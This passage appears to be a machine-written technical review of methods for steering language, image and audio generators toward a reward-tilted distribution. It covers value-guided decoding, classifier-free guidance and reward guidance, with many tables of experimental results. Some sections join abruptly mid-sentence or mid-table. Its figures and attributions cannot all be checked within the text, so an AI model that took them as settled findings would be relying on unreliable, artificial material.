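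Using the predictor to choose among several candidate blocks of text worked better. On the length task, choosing from six candidates per block matched ordinary best-of-50. This method applies best-of-n to each block in turn and is not designed to sample from the exponential tilt.

Q♯ estimates the soft value by learning the full distribution of future rewards, so the same network works for any β. When answers are either right or wrong, it only has to predict u, as FUDGE does. Q♯ also trains on text that the steered model writes up to a random point and the base model then finishes. The base model finishes the text because h is defined by that model's continuations. A second round of such data raised accuracy on validation problems by about one percentage point.

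Zhou and colleagues compared it with mean-value guidance on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). KL here is the divergence from the base model, measured in nats.

| Model and test | Base accuracy | Mean value: accuracy, KL | Q♯: accuracy, KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8%, 6.4 | 78.4%, 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5%, 7.4 | 85.1%, 3.7 |
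| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9%, 15.3 | 27.1%, 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3%, 26.8 | 46.7%, 8.7 |

Q♯ stays much closer to the base model and is slightly more accurate. The experiment does not measure its distance from the target, but that distance appears to be large. With a reward of 0 or 1, the exact tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^β. Zhou and colleagues used β = 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A problem that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts should then be solved 96% of the time. A majority vote among eight answers from the base model, Llama 3.1, was right on 57% of the MATH problems, so the exact tilt should solve at least about that many, whereas Q♯ solved 46.7%.

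The divergence is also too large for an exact tilt. At β = 10 with such a reward, the exact tilt is at most 6.7 nats from the base model, but Q♯ averaged 7.1 and 8.7 nats on MATH. Some of the excess may come from testing with temperature 0.8 and nucleus sampling.

### When small errors build up

A strong tilt magnifies errors in the predictor. At β = 5, if each estimated value can be off by 0.1, the odds between two tokens can be off by a factor of e, or about 2.7. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) therefore filters out tokens whose estimated value falls below a threshold. The paper argues that this is more robust, using a simple model in which errors push values towards the threshold. But the filter changes the target distribution and ignores differences in value among the tokens it keeps.

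Errors also accumulate as a text gets longer, as in the three-letter example from Rohatgi and colleagues. In another of their examples, the predictor's only fault is that it reacts one token late. The base model writes random bits, and the target draws a 1 with probability 0.73 at each step. Because the predictor is late, it gives 0 and 1 the same value, so the sampler reproduces the base model. The sampler's KL divergence from the target is 0.12 nats per token, or 120 nats over 1,000 tokens.

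Late information can still help if the sampler can go back. Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, which walks at random among unfinished texts. From a text s, it either adds token v with probability proportional to p(v | s) · ĥ(sv), where ĥ is the estimate of h, or deletes the last token with probability proportional to ĥ(s). It stays where it is in half of its steps, as the convergence proof requires. In the long run, the walk crosses each link between two texts equally often in both directions. It therefore visits finished texts in proportion to p(x) · w(x), even if ĥ is wrong for unfinished texts, as long as the walk uses the true weight w for finished ones.

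The drawback is that VGB needs a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the text's length, or with the square in an improved version, even when ĥ is always within a constant factor of h. With exact values for every beginning, sampling takes time proportional to the length, according to *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026).

Rohatgi and colleagues are among the few who compare samples with the target. On the three-letter task with trained predictors, VGB had a lower KL divergence from the target than ordinary value-guided sampling, and its advantage grew with length. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) uses learned look-ahead functions inside a particle method. It estimates the KL divergence between the sampled and target distributions in both directions, and proposes using these estimates to evaluate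 other control methods.

For larger models, Rohatgi and colleagues could make only partial comparisons. They asked Qwen-2.5-0.5B to write valid test cases for a Python function. VGB reduced the error in the distribution of test-case lengths from 92 to 70 on their scale, but did not reduce the error for the types of object in the tests. To save time in these experiments, they stopped each walk at the first finished text, which they acknowledge can bias the distribution.

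## Classifier-free guidance in image diffusion models

FUDGE steers unfinished text with a classifier trained for that purpose. Text-to-image models steer unfinished images in a similar way, but most of them do without a separate classifier. During training, developers hide the prompt or class label c for some of the images, so one network learns two scores. The conditional score describes noisy images that go with c, and the unconditional score describes noisy images in general. In classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced, the sampler follows a combination of the two:

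guided score = γ · ∇log pₜ(x | c) + (1 − γ) · ∇log pₜ(x)

The guidance scale γ is 1 for ordinary conditional sampling. Above 1, the sampler exaggerates the difference the prompt makes to the score. Older methods instead add the gradient of a separate classifier, and guidance by an external reward still works this way. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) states that unguided images tend to be incoherent and to stray from the prompt, and that almost all modern text-to-image models use guidance.

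The usual claim is that guidance samples from a distribution proportional to p(x | c)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ). By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to p(x) · p(c | x)^γ, so the claimed target is an exponential tilt of the unconditional model with reward log p(c | x) and strength γ.

### Adding noise before tilting

A diffusion sampler starts from noise and needs the score of the noisy target at every noise level. To get the noisy target, we have to tilt the clean distribution first and then add noise. Guidance instead adds noise to the conditional and unconditional distributions and then tilts, which gives a different density. At zero noise the order doesn't matter, and the guided score is exactly the gradient of the log of the claimed density.

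Guidance raises the expected value of p(c | x₀) to the power γ, where x₀ is the finished image, but the exact look-ahead function h is the expected value of p(c | x₀)^γ. Raising FUDGE's classifier to a power causes the same error.

Bradley and Nakkiran work through a case in which every image is a single number. Without a condition, the numbers have a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. With the condition, the variance is 1. At γ = 3, the claimed target has variance 0.5, so after adding noise of variance 1 it should have variance 1.5. The guided score at that noise level belongs to a Gaussian with variance 1.2, so it pulls samples too strongly towards zero. With guidance, the stochastic sampler DDPM and the deterministic sampler DDIM no longer give the same distribution:

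| γ | Claimed variance, 2/(γ+1) | DDPM, (2 − 2^(2−2γ))/(2γ−1) | DDIM, 2^(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.016 |

In their August 2024 paper, Bradley and Nakkiran say that for large γ the DDPM variance is about twice the target distribution's, but their formulas give about half. At γ = 3, the KL divergence from the target is 0.015 nats for DDPM and 0.097 for DDIM. These divergences add across independent dimensions, so for an image made of a thousand such dimensions they would be 15 and 97 nats.

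The two samplers often produce similar images in practice, but Bradley and Nakkiran do not settle why. In a test with three clusters, the samplers differed less when the clusters overlapped more.

### A predictor and a corrector

Bradley and Nakkiran also explain what guided DDPM does at each step. They use Langevin dynamics, a sampling method that repeatedly moves a little along the score of a fixed density and adds noise. If it runs long enough, its samples follow that density. Write s_c for the conditional score and s_u for the unconditional one. The guided score splits into two halves:

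γ · s_c + (1 − γ) · s_u = ½ · s_c + ½ · [(2γ − 1) · s_c + (2 − 2γ) · s_u]

The first term is the predictor, a DDIM step towards the plain conditional distribution, because a DDIM step follows half the score. The second term and the noise that DDPM adds together form the corrector, a Langevin step for the tilted noisy density with guidance scale 2γ − 1. At γ = 3, the corrector's guidance scale is 5. In the Gaussian example, the claimed density at scale 2γ − 1 has variance 1/γ, which for large γ is almost the same as the DDPM variance.

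One Langevin step per noise level is too few to reach the corrector's density. A sampler that used scale γ in the corrector and took many steps at each level should come close to the claimed target, but would need much more computation. Bradley and Nakkiran tried taking up to several corrector steps per level on Stable Diffusion XL, with 1,000 denoising steps. Judging by eye, they found that more corrector steps tended to improve image quality, sometimes even at γ = 1, while a larger γ tended to improve the match with the prompt. Their equivalence applies only to the stochastic sampler, although deterministic guidance is more common.

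### Away from the other classes

Guidance can change the output even when the claimed target doesn't depend on γ. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two classes, each on its own interval, one to the left of zero and one to the right. Every point in the right-hand interval belongs to the right-hand class, so p(c | x) is 1 there and the claimed target is the plain conditional distribution for every γ ≥ 1. Yet the paper proves that, as γ grows, deterministic guidance sends almost all samples to the end of the interval furthest from the other class.

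Guidance has this effect because it acts while noise still makes the class uncertain. At that stage the unconditional score points partly towards the other class, so subtracting it pushes the sample further from that class. Once the class is clear, the conditional and unconditional scores agree and the extra push stops, but by then the sample has moved too far. In the interval example, it overshoots the edge of the data and has to move back.

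The samples also move too far out when the data form two Gaussian clusters of variance 1, centred on −1 and +1. The right-hand class has a median of 1. At γ = 3, the claimed target has a median of about 1.40, but the samples obtained by solving the guided equation numerically have a median of about 1.96. For large γ, Chidambaram and colleagues prove that nearly all samples exceed √(γ − 1), whereas the claimed target moves outwards only about as fast as half the logarithm of γ.

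The overshoot also makes guidance sensitive to errors in the network. While a sample is outside the region where noisy training data was common, the learned score may be badly wrong and fail to bring it back. Chidambaram and colleagues construct cases where any non-zero average error in the scores means that a large enough γ leaves almost every sample outside the region the data occupies. They suggest choosing the largest γ at which the path does not swing out and return.

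### A penalty for disagreement along the path

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive an exact formula for deterministic guidance with any pair of smooth distributions. The produced density is proportional to

p(x | c)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ) · exp(−½ · γ(γ − 1) · D(x)).

D(x) is a total over the guided path that ends at x. At each noise level, we add the squared difference between the conditional and unconditional scores, multiplied by the rate at which the forward process adds noise. The formula starts from the claimed density and penalises images whose paths went through regions where the two scores differed greatly. The penalty vanishes at γ = 1. It also has no effect if D is the same for every image, because the normaliser then cancels it.

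In Bradley and Nakkiran's example at γ = 3, the claimed density is proportional to exp(−x²). Calculating D shows that the penalty contributes another factor of exp(−x²), so the product has variance 0.25, as in the table. The penalty pulls samples inwards here, but with the two clusters at −1 and +1 it pushes them outwards, because the scores differ most on paths that pass near the wrong cluster.

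Jiang and Ma tested the formula on ten points spaced evenly around a circle. The unconditional distribution is uniform, and the conditional one gives four neighbouring points twice the probability of the other six. They drew 200,000 samples with 50-step DDIM at each of four guidance scales. With constant guidance, the total variation distance between the samples and the distribution predicted by the formula was 0.01 to 0.02.

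The four favoured points have equal weight, so under the claimed target they would stay equally likely at every γ. In the samples, the rarest of them appeared 67% as often as the most common one at γ = 3, and 10% as often at γ = 9. The two at the ends of the group, next to the less likely points, almost disappeared.

Computing D for a single image requires following its whole path and evaluating both scores along the way, so the formula alone doesn't provide a way to sample from the claimed target. Feynman–Kac correctors, a particle method, approach that target by reweighting a population of partial samples.

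### Changing the guidance scale during sampling

The path formula still holds if γ varies with the noise level, which suggests varying γ to reduce the distortion. A standard noise schedule adds noise about 200 times as fast at the noisy end as at the clean end. Jiang and Ma argue that constant guidance therefore has too much influence at high noise, when the model settles the layout and main colours. Their schedule moves most of the guidance to intermediate noise levels while keeping the same average scale. In the circle example with γ = 9, a simpler version of this schedule kept the rarest favoured point 81% as common as the most common one.

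They then tested the full schedule on three versions of Stable Diffusion, using 1,000 prompts from the MS-COCO image collection. The table compares the schedule with constant guidance. FID measures how far the features of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. ImageReward is a learned score for perceived quality, and higher is better.

| Model | DDIM steps | Average γ | Constant: FID, ImageReward | Schedule: FID, ImageReward |
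|---|---|---|---|---|
| XL | 8 | 7 | 72.9, 0.21 | 76.8, 0.10 |
| XL | 8 | 23 | 105.4, −0.72 | 75.0, 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 23 | 82.3, −0.33 | 74.5, 0.03 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 23 | 72.8, 0.29 | 70.0, 0.34 |
| 2.1 | 8 | 23 | 79.9, −0.09 | 76.4, 0.24 |
| 2.1 | 32 | 23 | 72.6, 0.47 | 72.4, 0.54 |

The schedule helps most when guidance is very strong and the steps are few. With 32 steps, most of the advantage disappears, so much of what the schedule fixes at 8 steps is probably numerical error. At γ = 7, the schedule increases diversity on all three models, but by only 3% to 6% on a measure that compares 16 images per prompt. It does not improve FID on any of them, and makes it worse on XL. When each method uses its best γ, constant guidance has a slightly lower FID than the schedule on all three models, while the schedule has a higher ImageReward.

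These experiments show how useful the schedule is. They don't test the path formula on real images, and the schedule isn't designed to sample from the claimed density.

### Magnified features and a favoured image

The examples so far treat the unconditional model as an accurate model of all the data. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, point out that real unconditional models produce much worse images than conditional ones. They therefore represent the unconditional model as a single broad blob, a Gaussian with mean m and covariance Σ. The conditional distribution is a mixture of several Gaussians with the same covariance, whose centres μₖ are all equally far from m (measured relative to Σ). Deterministic guidance then produces exactly the density

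W(x) · Σₖ πₖ · N(x; m + γ(μₖ − m), γΣ),

where πₖ is the share of cluster k and N is a Gaussian density with the given mean and covariance. The mixture in this formula moves every cluster γ times as far from the unconditional mean, which magnifies the features that distinguish it. The factor W(x) depends on the starting noise from which the sampler reaches x. It is largest for the image that grows from zero noise and decreases as the starting noise gets larger.

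W arises because the sampler starts from noise with covariance Σ. The guided flow would produce the stretched mixture exactly if that noise had covariance γΣ. With covariance Σ, small starting noises, and the images they lead to, are too common.

A one-dimensional case shows how this affects variety. Suppose the conditional distribution has two well-separated clusters, with shares of 60% and 40%. Working out the formula gives these shares for the larger cluster:

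| γ | Claimed target | Deterministic guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 77% | 67% |
| 12 | 99% | 81% |

In this model an exact sampler would produce less variety than guidance does, the opposite of what happens on the circle.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that W cannot become arbitrarily narrow, and conclude that the collapse towards the zero-noise image is bounded. But the theorem doesn't guarantee the smaller cluster a minimum share. In the example, the clusters move further apart as γ grows, so the smaller cluster's share falls to about 4% at γ = 50 and continues towards zero.

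They looked for both effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 9-billion-parameter FLUX-Klein model and class-conditional models trained on ImageNet. They grouped the generated images into up to 16 clusters per prompt or class and measured how each cluster moved as γ increased to 12. The images moved along the predicted directions and had no net movement along random ones. At high γ, the clusters were also skewed towards the centre, as W predicts.

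To test the collapse, the researchers chose FLUX prompts whose unguided images were split almost evenly between two versions, such as an animal facing left or right. For each prompt and guidance scale, they generated images from 512 starting noises and used a vision-language model to sort the images by version. The true zero-noise images often contained severe artefacts, so the researchers replaced zero noise with ordinary noise that had its coarse structure removed. The version this produced became more common as γ grew, but the other did not disappear. The results therefore support the predicted direction of the collapse better than its exact size. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption of equal covariances is unrealistic, because unconditional images should vary more than conditional ones.

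### Guidance when tokens are masked

Some diffusion models generate text or molecules by starting with a row of masked tokens and filling them in. Guidance in these models combines the conditional and unconditional rates at which a mask turns into each token, raised to the powers γ and 1 − γ. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) proves that when there is only one token, this gives exactly the claimed target. The only noisy state is then the mask, which contains no information about the token, so the error in h is a constant that cancels. If no other class can produce the same tokens, guidance leaves the conditional distribution unchanged, whereas in the interval example it pushed samples to the edge.

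With two tokens, the result is no longer exact. In the example below, the first token is A or B, the second is 1 or 2, and γ is 5. The last column follows from the rates that He and colleagues derive.

| Output | Unconditional | Conditional | Claimed target | Guided sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.048 | 0.103 |
| A2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.048 | 0.077 |
| B1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.904 | 0.819 |
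| B2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

As in the DExperts example, guidance does not favour B if the sampler fills the first position first. But this sampler fills the positions in random order, so it sometimes chooses the second token first, which reduces the error. A1 and A2 should be equally likely, but A1 gets a higher probability because it shares its second token with B1.

### Repairing a weak model or reaching the target

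One response to these gaps is that nobody needed to sample from the claimed target. If the conditional model were perfect and users wanted typical images for their prompt, sampling without guidance (γ = 1) would be the right choice. On this view, guidance helps mainly because the model is imperfect. Bradley and Nakkiran cite an argument by Karras and colleagues that unguided sampling produces outliers, which guidance avoids. Karras and colleagues also replaced the unconditional model with a weaker version of the same conditional model. Both models then receive the same prompt, so the difference between their scores reflects the weaker model's faults more than the effect of the prompt.

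Jiang and Ma's results are consistent with this view. FID compares generated images with real ones, so guidance shouldn't improve it if the conditional model is already accurate. With constant guidance and 8 steps, the FID of Stable Diffusion XL improved from 91 at γ = 3 to 73 at γ = 7, then worsened to 105 at γ = 23. The diversity measure fell from 5.5 to 4.8 between γ = 3 and γ = 7. Guidance may have improved FID partly by compensating for the small number of steps rather than for faults in the network.

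Bradley and Nakkiran also trained a small network on a mixture of twelve clusters, one of which held 48% of the probability. The network learned the scores most accurately near that cluster. At γ = 3, samples from the learned scores agreed better with samples from the exact scores, but only because both concentrated on that cluster. The other eleven held more than half of the probability, so improving agreement this way can remove much of the variety.

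Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance*, do try to reach the claimed target. They show that the guided score lacks a term equal to γ − 1 times the gradient of a Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL divergence. It compares the distributions of clean images that could lie behind a noisy image, with and without the prompt. The missing term pushes samples apart. It is hard to compute but shrinks towards zero as the noise does, so guidance is nearly correct at low noise.

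Their method therefore begins with an image generated with little or no guidance. It adds moderate noise with standard deviation σ*, removes it with strong guidance, and repeats. With the exact score, these rounds would converge to the claimed target. In Bradley and Nakkiran's example at γ = 3, the method converges to a variance of 0.498 when σ* = 0.1, close to the target's 0.5, but each round removes only 2% of the remaining distance. When σ* = 1, each round removes 72%, but the variance converges to 0.39.

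Moufad and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with a small and a very large model, using 32 steps for every method. Precision measures how realistic the generated images are, and recall measures how much of the variety in real images they cover. Limited-interval guidance applies a constant γ at intermediate noise levels and no guidance elsewhere.

| Model and method | FID | Precision | Recall |
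|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary guidance | 2.30 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Small, limited interval | 1.71 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Small, Gibbs-like | 1.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Large, ordinary guidance | 1.81 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Large, limited interval | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Large, Gibbs-like | 1.48 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Gibbs-like guidance improves both quality and diversity over ordinary guidance, but it is hard to attribute this to sampling the claimed target more exactly. Limited-interval guidance does about as well, though it is not designed to sample that target, and both methods avoid strong guidance at high noise. The Gibbs-like runs also used only two rounds, with σ* at 1 or 2, which is far from the limit in which the method is exact. More rounds made FID worse because each round then had fewer steps.

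On a text-to-audio task, one round of Gibbs-like guidance had a Fréchet audio distance (the audio counterpart of FID) of 1.61, compared with 1.74 for limited-interval guidance and 1.78 for ordinary guidance. A second round raised the distance to 1.74 but improved another quality score from 7.31 to 7.64.

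## Reward guidance in image models

Classifier-free guidance can only strengthen the effect of a prompt or label that the model was trained to follow. Users who want something else, such as an image that scores well with a network trained on human preferences, can follow the gradient of a reward instead. The intended target is usually the exponential tilt, p(x) · exp(β r(x)) / Z. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) shows that the usual approximation misses this target. Its outputs cluster too tightly around the best images nearby and too rarely reach better images far away.

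Many recent image models are flow models, which are close relatives of diffusion models. Time t runs from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image, and a partly noisy image is xₜ = (1 − t) · noise + t · image. The network predicts the average velocity at each xₜ, and the sampler follows it. To produce the tilt, the sampler adds a push:

guided velocity = base velocity + ((1 − t)/t) · ∇log h(xₜ)

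Here h is the look-ahead function, and the factor (1 − t)/t comes from a noise schedule that makes the finished image independent of the starting noise.

### Guessing the finished image

The exact h averages exp(β r) over every finished image that could lie behind xₜ. Practical methods instead draw k guesses from the model's distribution of those images and use the plug-in estimate

ĥ(xₜ) = [exp(β r(guess 1)) + … + exp(β r(guess k))] / k.

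The program differentiates log ĥ with respect to xₜ by backpropagating through the reward and the network that made the guesses. Every guess adds computation, so k is usually small.

When the sampler takes many small steps, the randomness of the guesses averages out, but a bias remains because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. With a single guess, the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves β r(guess). If the reward is smooth, the sampler therefore follows β times the gradient of the mean reward. Mudgal and colleagues likewise used the mean reward in place of the soft value for text.

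### Too close to the maximum

Dandapanthula and Boffi solve a case in which the base model is Gaussian, with mean μ and variance σ², and the reward is −(x − a)², which is highest at a. The exact tilt is also Gaussian. Its mean lies a fraction 2βσ²/(1 + 2βσ²) of the way from μ to a, and it keeps 1/(1 + 2βσ²) of the variance. A sampler with one guess per step keeps only exp(−2βσ²) of the variance and moves the mean by the fraction

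2z · exp(−z²) · ∫₀ᶻ exp(u²) du, where z = σ√β.

| βσ² | Move towards a, exact | Move towards a, one guess | Variance kept, exact | Variance kept, one guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 33% | 42% | 67% | 61% |
| 1 | 67% | 108% | 33% | 14% |
| 3 | 86% | 126% | 14% | 0.2% |

For weak tilts, the one-guess sampler nearly matches the exact tilt. When βσ² is about 0.85 or more, the sampler overshoots a by up to 28%, whereas an exact tilt never overshoots a.

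The reason becomes clear if we compare the two pushes at one moment. Let m and v be the mean and variance of the finished image given xₜ. Working out the Gaussian average gives

log h = −β(m − a)² / (1 + 2βv) + a term that doesn't depend on xₜ,

so the slope of log h with respect to m is −2β(m − a)/(1 + 2βv). The mean reward is −(m − a)² − v, and β times its slope is −2β(m − a). One guess therefore pushes too hard by a factor of 1 + 2βv. While v is large, the later steps can still move the image towards a, and the exact h allows for this. The one-guess push does not. It sends the sampler past a because, early on, the average guess lies nearer to μ than the point where the sampler would actually finish.

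Extra guesses correct the error slowly. With k guesses, the push becomes an average that gives more weight to guesses with higher rewards. This average cannot lie beyond the most extreme guess, and the largest of k standard Gaussian draws averages at most √(2 log k). This bound is 2.0 for k = 8 and 3.7 for k = 1,000. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that if a k-guess sampler and a one-guess sampler start from the same noise, their outputs differ by at most a constant times √log k. But the error in the mean grows in proportion to the distance from μ to a. If a is far from anything the model normally produces, the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the square of that distance. The bound leaves open whether a few guesses are enough when a is close.

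In one test, the base variance was 0.5, β was 3, and *a* was 2.5 from the base mean. The formulas give a mean of 1.9 for the exact tilt and 3.1 for the one-guess sampler. Raising *k* did not help.

Flow map reward guidance, a related method, replaces the random guess with the image that the unguided deterministic sampler would reach from xₜ. It never overshoots a, but it also loses too much variance. If it moves the mean a fraction f of the way to a, it keeps (1 − f)² of the variance, whereas the tilt keeps 1 − f. For f = 2/3, it keeps one ninth of the variance instead of one third.

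### Damping the reward

Since one guess pushes too hard by a known factor, Dandapanthula and Boffi divide by it. Their reward damping replaces β with

βₜ = β / (1 + 2βv), where v = σ²(1 − t)² / [(1 − t)² + t²σ²].

The value of v falls from σ² at the start of sampling to zero at the end. When βσ² = 1, the schedule starts at a third of full strength and rises to full strength as the image takes shape. If the base model is Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, this schedule makes the one-guess sampler produce the tilt exactly, with no extra computation. For real images nobody knows σ, so the user tunes it by hand.

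Dandapanthula and Boffi point out that a smaller constant β cannot reproduce the tilt, but in the Gaussian case it comes close. When βσ² = 1 and a is one standard deviation from μ, the KL divergence of the one-guess distribution from the tilt is 0.41 nats, and halving β reduces it to 0.008. Much of the apparent over-concentration therefore occurs because guidance acts more strongly than its nominal β suggests, and a user who adjusts β by eye may remove much of the error without knowing it.

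Halving β no longer works when the data vary by different amounts in different directions. Along a direction with four times the variance, the halved guidance moves the mean 128% of the way and keeps 1.8% of the variance, while the tilt would move the mean 89% of the way and keep 11%. Damping has some of the same problem because its formula uses a single σ for all directions.

### Choosing between separated modes

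The second failure is that plug-in guidance can give the wrong probabilities to modes, which are separate clusters of likely images. Suppose the base model has two equally likely clusters, far apart on either side of zero, and the reward is 0 on the right and −R on the left. The exact tilt gives the right-hand cluster probability 1/(1 + exp(−βR)). Plug-in guidance gives it probability 1/2, however large R and k are. The reward is flat on both sides of the step, so its gradient is zero at every guess and guidance has no effect on the sample.

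The gradient cannot choose between the clusters, but best-of-n over guided runs can. It picks the better, right-hand cluster with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, as in the earlier model with two equally likely outputs. At βR = 1, the tilt gives that cluster probability 0.73. Two runs give 0.75, and three give 0.875, which is already too high. Matching the tilt takes log₂(1 + exp(βR)) runs, or about seven at βR = 5. In simulations at that strength, one-guess guidance chose the better cluster 50.2% of the time and best-of-4 chose it 93.1% of the time, close to the predicted 93.8%.

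A step reward is the worst case for a method that relies on gradients. Dandapanthula and Boffi argue that smooth rewards cause a similar problem, because a guess made from xₜ usually lands in the cluster that xₜ is already moving toward. A distant cluster contributes little to the guidance, even if its reward is very high. The exact h weights each cluster by its expected exp(β r), so a distant one can dominate. When the researchers replaced the step with a smooth bump in the right half, plug-in guidance did favour the right-hand cluster, and best-of-n strengthened the preference.

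Even with a step, moving xₜ to the right raises the mean reward, because more of the guesses land on the right. Gradients taken at individual guesses don't capture this increase, but an older estimator called REINFORCE can. It multiplies each guess's weight by the gradient of that guess's log-probability, so it needs only the reward's value. But an estimate of ∇log h still divides one noisy average by another. *Steepest Guidance* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) finds that this makes REINFORCE heavily biased for a Gaussian base with reward r(x) = x, where the ordinary plug-in gradient has no bias.

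They therefore drop the logarithm and follow β times the gradient of the mean reward, which REINFORCE can estimate without bias. They prove that the gain in mean reward is then exactly twice the penalty for moving away from the base model, so the method always improves on the base model's value of J. But it doesn't sample from the tilt, because for smooth rewards its average push equals the one-guess push. Their sampler adds fresh noise at each step, which softens the effect. In the Gaussian case at βσ² = 1, such a sampler gives a mean 86% of the way to a and 25% of the variance, between the exact tilt and the deterministic one-guess result.

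### Tests on a checkerboard and on FLUX.1

To test both corrections together, Dandapanthula and Boffi trained a small flow model on points spread evenly over the 18 dark squares of a checkerboard. The reward was a smooth bump near the centre, with β = 10. They used rejection sampling to draw exact samples from the tilt for comparison. The spread in the table is the sum of the variances in the two directions.

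| Method | Mean reward | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tilt | 0.914 | 0.457 |
| One guess | 0.764 | 1.930 |
| Eight guesses | 0.804 | 1.397 |
| Best-of-2, one guess | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| Best-of-4, one guess | 0.978 | 0.107 |
| Best-of-4, one guess, damped | 0.920 | 0.429 |

Plug-in guidance is too weak here, because many samples stay in squares far from the bump. Selecting the best of several runs corrects most of this, but best-of-4 overcorrects. Adding damping to best-of-4 brings the mean reward and the spread close to the tilt's, but plain best-of-2 does almost as well, matching the mean reward with slightly too much spread. Both n and σ are adjustable, and the distributions can differ even when these two figures agree.

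They also guided FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. One reward was blueness, the average blue in the image minus the red and green. In an image of a fox in a sweater, undamped guidance removed the orange from the fur, while damped guidance kept the fox orange and turned the sweater and background blue. When the reward favoured brightness in one corner, undamped guidance removed a welder from the image, but damped guidance did not.

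These pictures don't show that the schedule itself was responsible. The experiments rescaled each gradient to length 1 for numerical stability, so β directly set the size of every push. With the usual settings of β = 100 and σ = 0.1, the damped strength starts at 33 and is still only 34 halfway through. Guidance was applied at only five steps near the start, so damping amounted to a nearly constant strength of about 33. The experiments also included lower constant strengths of 30 or 50, but four images per setting are too few to tell whether damping works better than a lower constant strength.

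For mode selection, the prompt described a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER", and a vision-language model judged whether the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable. The reward was the log-odds of "yes". The table shows the average probability of "yes" over 20 images per method.

| Method | One image | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.781 | 0.857 | 0.885 | 0.904 | 7–15 |
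| One guess | 0.626 | 0.761 | 0.840 | 0.901 | 11–23 |
| Eight guesses | 0.776 | 0.851 | 0.881 | 0.910 | 37–76 |
| One guess, damped | 0.826 | 0.863 | 0.887 | 0.914 | 11–23 |

Undamped guidance lowered the reward, which the table reports as a probability. This doesn't fit Dandapanthula and Boffi's description of the result as reward hacking, in which a sampler raises the reward at the expense of the image. The eight-guess runs used half the nominal strength, which may explain their better result. With 16 images to choose from, all four methods score about the same. The case for guidance is weak even for small budgets, because two unguided images take only slightly longer than one damped image and the better of the two scores at least as well on average.

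### Conditioning on a noisy description

*Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* avoids estimating h by turning the reward into a condition. Suppose we add Gaussian noise of variance 1/(2β) to a finished output x and observe the value a. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of x given this observation is proportional to p(x) · exp(−β(x − a)²), which is exactly the tilt from the Gaussian example. This holds for any base distribution, including one with separated clusters.

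A diffusion sampler can treat the reward as a second noisy observation of the finished image, without extra evaluations. The first observation is the partly denoised image. The sampler merges the two into a single observation with less noise and runs the ordinary denoiser on the result. With a perfect denoiser, the outputs follow the tilted distribution exactly. The method works for linear rewards and for quadratic rewards that favour closeness to a point, but sampling under some other quadratic rewards is NP-hard.

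Users rarely want closeness in pixels, so the method applies the reward to an embedding, a list of numbers that describes an image's content. For ImageNet, the researchers trained a model that generates an image together with its embedding from CLIP, a network that links images and text. They tilted the model towards a higher aesthetic score, which is a linear function of the embedding. The comparison method follows the gradient of the score at a single denoised image, which is the average of the possible finished images. MUSIQ is an aesthetic predictor that doesn't use CLIP, and precision measures realism.

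| Method | Aesthetic score | MUSIQ | Precision | GPU-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.71 | 4.18 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Best-of-16 | 5.41 | 4.63 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| Reward gradient, β = 3.5 | 5.47 | 4.36 | 0.56 | 3.8 |
| Semantic noising, β = 3.5 | 5.37 | 4.73 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Reward gradient, β = 5 | 5.83 | 4.41 | 0.51 | 3.8 |
| Semantic noising, β = 12 | 5.81 | 5.09 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

Following the reward gradient raises the aesthetic score but improves MUSIQ much less, which suggests that the gain comes partly from quirks of the aesthetic predictor. Semantic noising improves both scores with the compute needed to generate a single sample.

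The researchers also compared the generated images with the exact tilt of their learned model, which they estimated by reweighting 1,024 untilted images per class. Up to β = 3.5, the generated images matched the tilt in aesthetic score and precision. At β = 3.5 the estimate's effective sample size had fallen to 18 per class, so they could not test stronger tilts. The match also depends on a coefficient that in theory should have no effect, because every embedding has the same length. At the value they chose, the generated embeddings overshot the tilt but the images did not, so some of the agreement may come from errors that cancel.

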